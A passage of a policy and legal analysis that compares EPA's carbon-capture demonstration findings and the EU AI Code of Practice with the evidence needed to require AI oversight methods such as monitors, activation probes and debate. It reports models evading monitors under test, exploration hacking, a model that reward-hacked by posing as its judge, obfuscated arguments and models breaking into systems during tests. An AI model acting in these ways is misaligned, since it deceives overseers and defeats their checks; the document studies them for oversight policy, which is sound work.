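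EPA relied heavily on two plants, and the evidence from each was mixed. Boundary Dam was designed to capture 90 per cent of the carbon dioxide from a 110-megawatt unit. It reached about that rate for some periods, but equipment faults, including a compressor failure in 2021, kept its long-run average well below that. Petra Nova, in Texas, captured about 92 per cent of the carbon dioxide in the gas it treated between 2017 and 2020. But it treated only a little over a third of the gas from one coal unit, so it captured about a third of that unit's emissions. It also got its heat and power from a separate gas-fired plant whose emissions it did not capture. Petra Nova's owners were selling the carbon dioxide to an oil field, so they shut the project down when the oil price fell in 2020. It restarted in 2023.

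EPA's supporters could reply that the chemistry does not prevent a plant from treating all its gas, and that later designs had corrected many of Boundary Dam's faults. EPA also cited smaller projects and statements from equipment makers. *Sierra Club* and *Lignite* arguably allow this kind of reasoning, but it was a large step from these plants to steady 90 per cent capture across a national fleet.

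An oversight result can mislead in the same way as Petra Nova's 92 per cent figure. If a monitor catches 92 per cent of the harmful actions it reads but reads only a third of what a company's agents do, it catches about 31 per cent of all their harmful actions, assuming these are equally common in the activity it doesn't read.

### The objections and the repeal

Several utilities and nearly two dozen Republican-led states sued over the 2024 rule (Plumer, 2026, *States Sue Over Trump’s Repeal of Climate Rules for Power Plants*). They argued that the limits were unachievable and would destabilise the grid. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the rule that July because the challengers had not shown they were likely to succeed, and the Supreme Court also declined to suspend it. After the administration changed, the D.C. Circuit paused the case without deciding whether 90 per cent capture was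 adequately demonstrated.

In June 2025, under the new administration, EPA's *Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards for Fossil Fuel-Fired Electric Generating Units* (2025) proposed to repeal the limits. It argued mainly that American power plants do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution; if so, it would not matter whether capture worked. Alternatively, it argued that 90 per cent capture was neither adequately demonstrated nor reasonable in cost, and that companies were very unlikely to build the necessary infrastructure by 2032.

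The Iowa Attorney General (2025), writing for a group of states opposed to the rule, also told EPA that capture had not yet been adequately demonstrated and that its cost was unreasonable. The R Street Institute, which favours free-market policies, thought EPA had been wrong to choose capture and had probably underestimated what the rule would cost. The environmental groups CATF and NRDC (2025) defended the 2024 finding. They pointed out that EPA had not questioned in its proposal whether transport and storage were demonstrated, and they accused the agency of inventing a new standard for adequate demonstration.

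EPA signed the final repeal on 14 September 2026. It based the repeal on a re-evaluation of the best system of emission reduction, according to *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. In a fact sheet, EPA (2026) said the 2024 rule relied on technology "not available at the scale and pace required". *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026) reports that the utilities' trade association supported repealing the capture-based limits.

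Health and environmental groups sued within days, and 21 states and four cities followed on 1 October. Jones (2026) reported in *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States* that there was no ruling on the merits as of 3 November. The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November, more than five years before any plant would have had to meet a capture-based limit.

Much of the dispute is about whether the equipment only has to work on a power station or whether the whole industry must also be able to install it by a certain date. Two imperfect plants and some sound engineering may be enough to meet the first standard, but the second also requires evidence about pipelines, storage sites, permits and construction crews. An AI monitor could meet the second standard more easily, because a company can copy software to every data centre it runs, although it may still lack the spare computing power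 or the reviewers.

The cost estimates were just as unstable. In 2025 EPA expected the repeal to save $19 billion in compliance costs. GAO reported that EPA's figure for the final rule was $160 billion, while EPA's fact sheet gave "up to $310 billion". These totals may not measure the same things. In 2024 EPA had subtracted a federal tax credit for captured carbon dioxide from the plants' costs, which made capture look cheap. In 2026 it counted the money taxpayers would save on such credits as a benefit of repeal, so the same subsidy made capture look expensive.

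The repeal also left EPA in an awkward position. E&E News' *EPA’s power plant repeal could leave some rules in place* had anticipated that the agency might have to argue against carbon capture in court while its own rules still contained a capture-based limit. That limit, set in 2015 for new coal plants, remains, although EPA has proposed to repeal it along with every other greenhouse gas limit for power plants. SEJ's *Trump’s Power Plant Air Rule Revives Old Carbon Capture Dispute* (2026) adds that the administration has at other times promoted and subsidised the technology. AI companies have likewise praised their safety tests as rigorous but called the science too immature for legislation.

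Sceptics can fairly cite this history, because an election led to the repeal of the limits even though Section 111 gives demonstrations an explicit legal role, which no American frontier AI statute does. But the hopeful view still partly holds, because opponents had to argue about the evidence and the agency had to give reasons for the repeal that a court can review.

### Plants built with government money

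Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which funded cleaner coal technology, EPA may not consider a technology adequately demonstrated "solely by reason of" its use at plants that received assistance under the Act. A similar restriction covers plants that claimed certain tax credits for advanced coal projects.

Petra Nova had received about $190 million from a federal clean coal programme, so EPA could not rely on it alone. The restriction does not apply to Canadian government money, which Boundary Dam had received, so Boundary Dam was safer to cite in court even though it was less reliable.

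EPA's 2013 proposed rule for new coal plants relied on several federally assisted projects, and members of Congress objected that the restriction made this unlawful. EPA replied that the word "solely" let it count such projects if it also had other evidence, and it kept that reading in the later rules.

A restriction like this has reasonable arguments in its favour. A subsidised plant may show that a technology works without showing that anyone can afford it. Companies may also refuse to host a trial if success would impose a new duty on them. But private investors seldom pay for the first plant of its kind, so the restriction tends to exclude the earliest evidence, which is often the only evidence available.

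Governments also fund oversight research, for example through the AI Security Institute's grants for alignment work. The 2005 Act has no bearing on AI, but if an AI statute copied its wording, a regulator could not rely on government-funded trials alone. It would also need a supporting result from a developer, charity or university that did not use government money. The argument about cost is weaker for software. A grant can hide what a power station costs to build, but it does not change a monitor's compute overhead, which anyone with access to a similar model can remeasure. The argument about willing hosts applies more strongly to AI, because few companies have frontier models on which to run a realistic trial.

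### A similar finding for an oversight method

A power station releases its carbon dioxide through a stack, where instruments can measure it hour by hour, so the reading rises if the capture equipment fails. A monitor for AI agents records only the misbehaviour it catches, so there is no comparable measurement of how much it misses.

Suppose a company's monitor catches 95 harmful actions in a year. It missed five if it caught 95 per cent of all harmful actions, and 405 if it caught 19 per cent. The company's log would be the same in both cases, unless the missed actions caused damage that somebody noticed and traced to the model. A limit on the number of harmful actions that a monitor misses would therefore be very hard to enforce, and a company with a poor monitor might appear to comply more easily than one with a good monitor.

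A regulator could instead measure the catch rate by having a red team plant harmful actions and counting how many the monitor finds. The result is reliable only if the planted actions resemble what a misbehaving model would do. A capable model might behave differently when it detects signs of a test, or learn which actions the monitor overlooks. Tests of how well a solvent captures carbon dioxide do not have this problem, because the gas does not adapt to the test or the solvent.

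When pollution is impractical to measure, Section 111 lets EPA require particular equipment or working practices, again based on what has been adequately demonstrated. An owner may use an alternative after showing that it reduces emissions at least as much. EPA has used this approach for leaks from valves and pipes, which do not pass through a stack. Operators have to inspect the equipment at set intervals and repair the leaks they find.

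This is probably the better model for AI. A rule could require a developer to monitor every action its agents take, have an outside red team test the monitor every few months, and update the monitor to catch any attacks it missed. A developer could use a different method after showing that it did at least as well in the same tests. Developers would have less freedom than under a numerical limit, but an inspector could check whether they had complied.

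Before it wrote such a rule, the regulator would need findings similar to those EPA made for carbon capture.

| Part of the finding | Carbon capture in the 2024 rule | A monitor for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the system reduces | Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity, measured at the stack | Harmful actions that take effect, estimated from planted ones |
| Evidence that it works | One full unit in Canada, part of a unit in Texas, smaller projects and makers' statements | Results from at least one commercial system under attack by a capable red team |
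| Evidence that it works elsewhere | Engineering studies and similar exhaust gases | Trials on models from several developers, including newer ones |
| Cost | Cost of equipment, energy, transport and storage, less tax credits | Compute overhead, reviewers' wages, delay and blocked legitimate work |
| Time to comply | Nearly eight years | Probably months |

A monitor could plausibly meet most of these requirements. Developers already run monitors on commercial systems, and *Lignite* suggests that a court might accept some extrapolation from one company's agents to another's. Extrapolation to future models would be much harder to defend, because next year's model may be better at hiding what it is doing, whereas coal burns much the same from year to year. EPA has to review its standards for new plants only every eight years, and an AI rule reviewed that rarely would be obsolete for most of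 that time. The regulator would need to treat its finding as temporary and repeat the tests whenever developers released significantly more capable models.

Debate is much further from meeting the test, because there is no agreed way to measure how training with it changes what a model tends to do. A judge's improved score on reading questions would probably count as the kind of "experimental" evidence the House committee wanted to exclude.

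Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have suggested that governments set the outcomes they want from AI and license private regulators to achieve them. Like section 111, this would set the required result and leave the method open, but it would not base the strictness of that result on what someone has demonstrated. The EU's Code comes closer to doing that by referring to the "state of the art".

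## "State of the art" in the European code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly meaning that the models are among the most capable available and could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 55, these companies (called "providers" in the Act) must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

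The Act gives little detail about how to carry out these duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail, and its Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than with other methods. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must find another adequate way to show that it meets them. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code also informs how the Commission assesses those alternatives.

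The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

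### Best practice and the research forefront

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter of the code, whose glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The glossary defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at a given time.

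The difference between best practice and the state of the art matters a great deal for a method that no developer has adopted, which can hardly be best practice however well it works. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. A group that small could keep a method out of best practice by declining to use it, much as California's carmakers tried to introduce pollution controls only together. The providers could not keep it out of the state of the art that way, because a university's result can be at the forefront of research even if no company uses anything based on it.

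In 1978, in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described a similar distinction among the standards in German technology law. Under "generally recognised rules of technology", officials only have to find out what most practitioners accept, so the law lags behind new developments. Under "state of the art", general acceptance is not decisive and the law can keep up, but officials must themselves settle disputes among engineers. The AI Office will face the same difficulty, although the Code's two terms are not the same as the German ones.

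Under the Code's first recital, signatories will often have to use "at least the state of the art" for their measures to be appropriate, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Suppose most providers use a monitor that catches 80 per cent of harmful actions, and researchers publish one that catches 95 per cent under equally hard tests. A provider using the first monitor could not easily argue that it conclusively rules out the risk, because it misses one harmful action in five. The provider would have a reason to match the published result even if none of its competitors had.

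The sixth recital is the closest the Code comes to rewarding low compute overhead. If providers can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, their innovation should count as advancing the state of the art and as "meriting consideration for wider adoption", which is much weaker than a duty to adopt it. The recital mentions only demonstrations by providers, so an outside researcher's result fits the glossary's definition better.

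Under these clauses, the state of the art can advance without anyone amending the Code or citing a paper in it, which answers part of the sceptics' argument that technical papers rarely change law. Providers may also find such papers themselves, because the Code suggests literature reviews as one way to gather the information that must inform their model evaluations.

But recitals in EU texts guide interpretation and do not create duties of their own. The definition also lacks the American requirement that a technology be reliable and not exorbitantly costly. A debate experiment could be at the forefront of research long before anyone could use debate to make a commercial model safer. The Code deals with this mainly through the word "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

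### Stricter standards for tests than for safeguards

The Code's numbered Measures, which set out what signatories commit to do, set stricter requirements for how providers test their models than for which safeguards they use.

| What the provider must do | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|
| Write a framework for managing systemic risk (Measure 1.1) | State of the art |
| Evaluate the model (Measure 3.2) | At least state of the art |
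| Work out how harm could occur and estimate the risk (Measures 3.3 and 3.4) | At least state of the art |
| Test whether the safeguards work (Appendix 3.3) | At least state of the art |
| Put safeguards in place (Measure 5.1) | "Appropriate", including robust enough against attack |

According to the glossary, a measure can be appropriate through "best practices, the state of the art" or something more innovative. A provider could therefore argue that best practice is enough for its safeguards, and the AI Office would have to rely on the first recital to argue otherwise. The AI Office would have a much stronger case against a provider that used outdated methods to test those safeguards. An oversight researcher who wants to influence compliance might do better to publish a way of measuring what monitors miss than another monitor.

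Measure 5.1 gives only examples of safeguards. They include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative guarantees about its behaviour, emerging methods for making its chain of thought transparent, and defences against a model that can subvert its other safeguards. The examples don't include debate or any other scalable oversight method. Training with debate might count as "changing the model behaviour in the interests of safety", but the Code's examples of that are teaching a model to refuse certain requests or answer them unhelpfully.

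Under Measure 4.1, the provider also sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin. Once it has met them, the Code does not clearly require it to add a better safeguard, even a very cheap one. The British duty to do what is reasonably practicable does not end when such criteria are met.

Before releasing a model, the provider must give the AI Office a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable and stating the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). This is similar to a safety case. The report must also describe every safeguard, how it satisfies Measure 5.1 and what its limitations are (Measure 7.3). If the AI Office asks, the provider must explain why it relied on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one (Measure 10.1). A demonstration affects these explanations most immediately,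 because it can make a weak one harder to defend.

### A low-cost monitor, clause by clause

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) is a suitable test of these clauses. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal numerical activity as input, to flag conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models given the same conversations, but needed only about a millionth of the computation. The researchers suggested using a probe as a first filter and sending the conversations it flags to a monitor that uses more computation.

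Suppose a provider has a language-model monitor that would add 5 per cent to its computation if it read every conversation. To save money, the provider has it read one conversation in ten, which adds 0.5 per cent. If a probe instead screened every conversation and sent 2 per cent of them to the monitor, the provider would screen ten times as many conversations and add about 0.1 per cent in total, a fifth as much computation.

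| Clause | What the clause asks for | What the probe result changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 6 | Recognition for methods that are at least as safe and more efficient | A provider that repeated the result on its own model could claim to have advanced the state of the art |
| Measure 5.1 | Appropriate safeguards | The AI Office could ask whether reading one conversation in ten is still appropriate |
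| Measure 7.3 | A description of each safeguard's limitations | The provider should already be reporting that its monitor skips nine conversations in ten, but the omission now looks avoidable |
| Measure 10.1 | Reasons for relying on a particular method | The provider can no longer easily justify the gap by its cost |
| Appendix 3.3 | State-of-the-art tests of safeguards | If the provider installs the probe, it must test whether the probe works as planned, whether anyone has got round it and how likely its effectiveness is to change |

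The provider would still have reasonable objections. The experiment tested whether probes could recognise high-stakes conversations, whereas Measure 5.1 calls for safeguards that withstand attack, and users may learn to phrase requests in ways that a probe misses. A separate probe also has to be trained for each model. The provider could answer the AI Office by testing a probe on its own model and reporting that it failed, which would be useful to know. Or it could say that its risks are acceptable without a probe, and the argument would then be about its criteria for acceptable risk.

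Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case that the risks are acceptable has been materially undermined. One example is a development that materially improves the state of the art of evaluation methods or undermines the external validity of earlier tests. The probe paper would probably not trigger an update, since a cheaper monitor does neither, but a paper with a new attack that got most harmful conversations past the provider's existing monitor probably would. Research that breaks a safeguard can therefore have a legal effect sooner than research that offers a better one.

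Even without such a trigger, a provider must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Office can therefore ask about new methods regularly.

Outside researchers could strengthen the case by repeating the experiment on current commercial models. Measure 3.5 requires providers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including any chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access would help researchers test a monitor that reads text, but testing a probe requires access to the model's internal activity, which the Code mentions only as something formal evaluation teams should have where appropriate.

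### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office had few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The chapter's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. They had also warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier and working out how they affected the office. If that is still true, the AI Office could easily miss a new oversight result.

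Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its practices matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The same day, senior Commission officials told reporters that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*). They were responding to incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

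The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. He adds that it asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55.

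In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. She said the requests dealt with security, "external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

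That question could become the first real test of the standard for oversight methods. As Martino Lena recounts, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra model's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. OpenAI released the model anyway, treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Measure 7.5 lists a less legible chain of thought as information that the AI Office may need. But the Code does not set a minimum level of legibility, so the AI Office would have to argue that OpenAI's safeguards as a whole were inappropriate. Its case would be stronger if somebody had demonstrated an affordable way to keep the reasoning of such a capable model legible.

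The Commission may open formal investigations into both companies in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said that it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research activities and the incidents happened during testing, so the cases may also depend on whether the Act covers models that escape at that stage, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission could therefore win or lose without deciding what the state of the art requires.

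### Criticism that providers set their own criteria

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers decide what counts as relevant and what makes a justification adequate. Some of these choices look technical but involve value judgements. When OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, for example, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. This is a cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures and report a result that looks safer.

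GovAI, a research organisation, makes a similar criticism about biological risks. It finds that providers' evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, and that outsiders have limited information about how providers monitor and respond to new findings. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results.

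These criticisms matter for oversight methods because a provider that claims to be at the state of the art is comparing its methods with others. If one provider tests its monitor against a weak red team and another uses a strong one, their catch rates don't show whose monitor is better, or whether either matches a published result. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which providers make such judgements, and that providers explain each choice. This would make the choices easier to challenge, but the AI Office would still need a common test to decide which monitor was better.

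The AI Office can reduce providers' discretion in several ways without rewriting the Act. Signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with any guidance the Office issues on the Act, so the Office could publish a test procedure for monitors or describe the methods it currently regards as state of the art. The chapter's chairs recommended such continuous guidance and a regular review of the text, for example every two years.

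The European Commission has published material on narrower questions. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment about who in a company is responsible for managing risk. It considers the text's wording, context and purpose, and how the commitment reflects best practice in other safety-critical industries. A similar analysis of Measure 5.1 could look beyond what AI companies currently accept. The AI Office has also reported on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

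### Harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is formally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Article 55 reserves this presumption for harmonised standards, although Martino Lena describes the Code as creating one too. Providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is available.

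The Commission's original request for AI standards, in 2023, covered high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not general-purpose models. The Code's fourth recital says that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects. The chapter's chairs hope it can be a starting point for global standards, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought in 2025 that it might indicate the norms that would shape expectations worldwide.

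A harmonised standard could add details the Code lacks, such as an agreed test for monitors and a minimum catch rate. But standards bodies usually work by consensus, often over several years, and companies take a large part in the drafting. The standard would probably be closer to best practice than to the forefront of research. A provider that followed it would also keep its presumption of compliance after researchers had demonstrated a better method, at least until the standards bodies revised the text or the Commission withdrew its recognition of the standard.

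## Whether laboratory results on debate can support a safety case

A provider that signs the EU's Code has to explain to the AI Office why it considers its model's risks acceptable. If the explanation relied on debate, the provider would have to connect experiments on reading-comprehension questions or mathematics to the behaviour of its own product. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Security Institute, sets out what such an argument would need. Unlike the system in the example from Buhl's 2024 paper, the system it considers could do serious harm, so the developer has to argue that it will not.

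Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI system slightly better than people at AI research, which its developer uses only inside the company. One copy advises staff but cannot run code. Another carries out research in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours, then returns something like a research paper. The same work would take a person one or two weeks. Staff then reset the datacentre. The developer avoids questions that turn on value judgements, because human judges are more likely to be biased about them. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data or hiding a bug, and the developer relies on the false result.

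The developer would have to defend four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The system has learned to play debate well | A proof that good play is possible with realistic computing power, signs that training has levelled off, and grounds to believe that the system held nothing back |
| A system that plays well gives mostly honest answers | A proof that debate reaches the same results as a full examination of the arguments, and tests of how reliably people judge |
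| The system stays honest in use | Records showing that debate training continues during deployment, with frequent enough updates |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | An analysis of how many bad actions serious sabotage would take, and of how many the system could get away with |

In the sketch, honesty simply means giving correct answers. An innocent mistake therefore counts against the system as much as a lie.

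### The experiments available in 2025

The best results at the time came from experiments in which the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about stories they had not read. Two AI debaters who had the story argued for different answers and could quote from it. AI judges got 48 per cent of the questions right without a debate and 76 per cent with one. For human judges, the figures were 60 and 88 per cent.

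Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback. The consultant has an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time.

Hiding the story from the judge makes the experiment easy to run, but it may also explain much of debate's benefit. Debaters can help by quoting a decisive sentence the judge hasn't seen, whereas a person supervising a superhuman system may have all the facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when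 the consultant's side was chosen at random. This is a weak baseline, because half the time the judge heard only the case for a wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the text was hidden, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

When Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch, they had good evidence that debate could pass hidden information to a judge, but little that it could make up for a judge's lack of ability. Most of the experiments had also used debate only to help a judge answer questions, whereas the sketch relies on it as a training method.

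### Learning to play debate well

The developer wants debate training to continue until neither debater could do better by playing differently, which game theorists call an equilibrium, but training may settle on worse strategies. One possible reason is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might know a good way to expose fabricated data but never use it. Training would then never reward that strategy, and the debater's results would level off as though it had no better strategy to learn.

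Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule out exploration hacking and call this a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the opponent gains little, the frozen debater was probably playing as well as it could. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have since reported early evidence from small models that exploration hacking could be a significant problem in debate training.

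Training on debate can work in less hostile conditions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first study to show that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win. The most informative result so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems using feedback from an AI judge (RLAIF). One copy of the model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answer was correct. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

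Without a critic, the model learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or another participant. By 60 per cent of the way through training, it did this almost every time, and its rewards rose while its mathematics got worse. With a critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the true answers. Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

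The gain of two percentage points is small. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with a critic, but fell without one. A developer who trains a model on open-ended research has no answer key, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the model learned to play debate as well as possible. The critic's rewards levelled off early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic could do better. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when they rewarded it for judging solutions against the true answers, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. A plateau in training, which is part of the evidence the sketch calls for, can therefore occur while the model still has abilities that the debate isn't bringing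 out.

The debate also worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think an unrestricted critic will probably learn to exploit the judge. They also describe a concurrent experiment by another team in which solutions improved but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

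### Whether good play leads to honest answers

People can't check all of a superhuman system's answers, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that would take far more work. In it, debaters pursue every possible argument and counterargument, and human judges settle each one. This procedure is supposed to reach the truth nearly every time. A real debate follows only one line of argument, and the developer has to show that good debaters arrive at the same result.

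Obfuscated arguments could let a dishonest debater win. They contain a flaw that neither debater can find, even if both know it is there. Suppose a debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the claim is false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into five ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these five claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which to challenge. If it picks the wrong range, it loses a debate it should have won. Obfuscated arguments have also arisen in experiments, as Beth Barnes described in 2020.

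*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely each of these is to be true. The prover must then pick an estimate it thinks is too high or too low, and it gains more the further off the estimate is. If one of five claims is false and neither debater can tell which, the estimator can give each an 80 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, whose estimate is only 20 points too low, so it gains little from hiding the flaw.

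Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can always come out ahead on average if it can answer all the smaller questions and its argument is stable. They also proved that an estimator can cap a prover's average winnings at a level that depends on how often its answers are correct. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and in the proof the amount grows more than eightfold with each additional claim per step. Provers would therefore have to break their arguments into only a few claims per step.

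An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong. A chain of 50 essential steps is much less stable, because a 1 per cent doubt about each step could add up to a 50 per cent doubt about the conclusion. Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct. This is safe, but it could make the system useless for research that depends on long chains of reasoning. Buhl and colleagues were not yet sure how to show that the arguments in their setting would be stable.

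An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error. Before using such a proof in a safety case, a developer would need someone independent to check it.

The theorem also describes how ideal players behave but does not show that training produces such players. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train models on the full protocol, using reading questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent. The prover hardly changed its behaviour and often produced smaller claims barely related to the original. The models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and the debates were short, so the failure is weak evidence about larger models. The work also did not progress far enough to test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. Kenton and colleagues'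 successful training run used much simpler rules, which the theorem does not cover.

### How reliably judges decide

Random mistakes by judges should average out over many rounds of training. Consistent mistakes are more serious because training will teach the debaters to exploit them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could correct people's existing beliefs. Across five experiments, 507 people judged questions on scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Reading a debate raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made no significant difference. This is the best evidence so far that debate helps people when the debaters have no text hidden from the judges. But the judges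 were still wrong more than two times in five after reading a debate. A weighted vote among several judges was correct 65.3 per cent of the time.

The sketch relies on AI models that imitate human judges, since people could not judge enough debates to train a model. Carro and colleagues found mixed results for AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, although the fall could have been due to chance.

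Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for consistent mistakes in how people judge debates. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. Among 369 people, the rewrites moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. However, training debaters to win would select tactics in much the same way, over many more attempts.

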